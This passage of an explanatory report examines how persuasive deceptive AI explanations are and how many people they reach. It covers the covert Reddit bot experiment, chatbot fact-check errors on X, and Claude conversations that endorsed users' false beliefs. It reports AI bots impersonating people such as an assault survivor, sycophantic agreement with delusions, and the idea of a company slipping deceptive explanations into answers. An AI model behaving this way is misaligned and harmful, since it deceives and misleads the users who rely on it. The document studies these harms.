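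The people in this experiment had asked others to change their minds, so they were probably easier to persuade than most. But they were unpaid and could look things up, and according to the researchers, no user raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI arguments can change opinions outside the laboratory.

The Reddit experiment provides little evidence about whether deception helps. Most of the forum's questions are matters of opinion, such as whether teachers of scarce subjects should earn more. The bots did deceive people about who was speaking, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A made-up personal history might make an argument more persuasive,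 but the researchers did not test the same replies without one.

After the researchers told them about the experiment by email, the forum's moderators revealed it in late April 2025 and called it unauthorised. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university at first defended its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

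Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university said the results would not be published and that it was investigating. The findings are therefore available only as a summary of the four-month experiment. A similar test of factual falsehoods would be even harder to justify, since researchers could not be sure of correcting everyone who had read them.

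### How strong and how often

The total effect of deceptive explanations depends on how many people read them as well as on how persuasive they are. If N people read an AI's answer, f is the share of answers that are false, and s is the share of readers a false answer persuades, then

number of people misled = N × f × s.

Nearly all of the experiments in the earlier sections measure s. Evidence about N and f has to come from real use. On X, for example, users can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one bot was wrong each time, so their average error rate across the posts both rated was at least 6.8%. At that rate, all the requests would have produced about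 114,000 wrong answers.

The table combines this figure with the 12.8-point effect of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, assuming one reader per answer. For comparison, it includes an imaginary campaign that reaches only 1,000 people, using a chatbot as persuasive as GPT-5 was when it argued for falsehoods in the study by Jones and colleagues.

| | Wrong fact-checks on X | Deceptive campaign |
|---|---|---|
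| People reached | 114,000 | 1,000 |
| Share persuaded | 12.8% | 63% |
| People misled | about 14,500 | 630 |

The weaker effect misleads 23 times as many people. The estimate for X is rough, because posts that both bots rated may be harder than average and the 12.8-point figure comes from an old model and four headlines. *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that the bots' answers often reach only small audiences, so assuming one reader per answer is more reasonable than it looks. The bots' wrong answers were presumably mistakes, and the same requests also produced many correct answers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 people, the bots' fact-checks affected belief accuracy about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

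In the main experiment, deceptive explanations moved ratings about 1.7 times as far as honest ones. The number of people who see a false explanation can easily vary by a factor of a hundred, so it affects the total harm far more than deception's persuasive advantage does.

Serious cases appear to be rare in ordinary chatbot use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. If 700 million people had one conversation each in a week, that rate would still mean up to 700,000 such conversations, though the users involved would not necessarily come to believe something false.

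In the laboratory, a deceptive AI usually argues against what people believe. In ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues found cases in which Claude instead endorsed a user's own story of persecution or special spiritual status. Such agreement might shift belief only slightly, since the user is already near the top of the belief scale, but it could make a false belief harder to correct. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

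Anyone who wants to deceive people must first find an audience. When Chen and colleagues offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot, 8,253 saw the advertisement and only 73 sent at least two messages. The researchers still estimated that a chatbot could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising.

That comparison uses different assumptions for the video and the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median guess, a vote won by video would cost about $7, far less than one won by chatbot.

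A company that runs a popular assistant does not have to pay for people's attention, because users already come to the assistant with questions. The company could include deceptive explanations in the answers at almost no extra cost.
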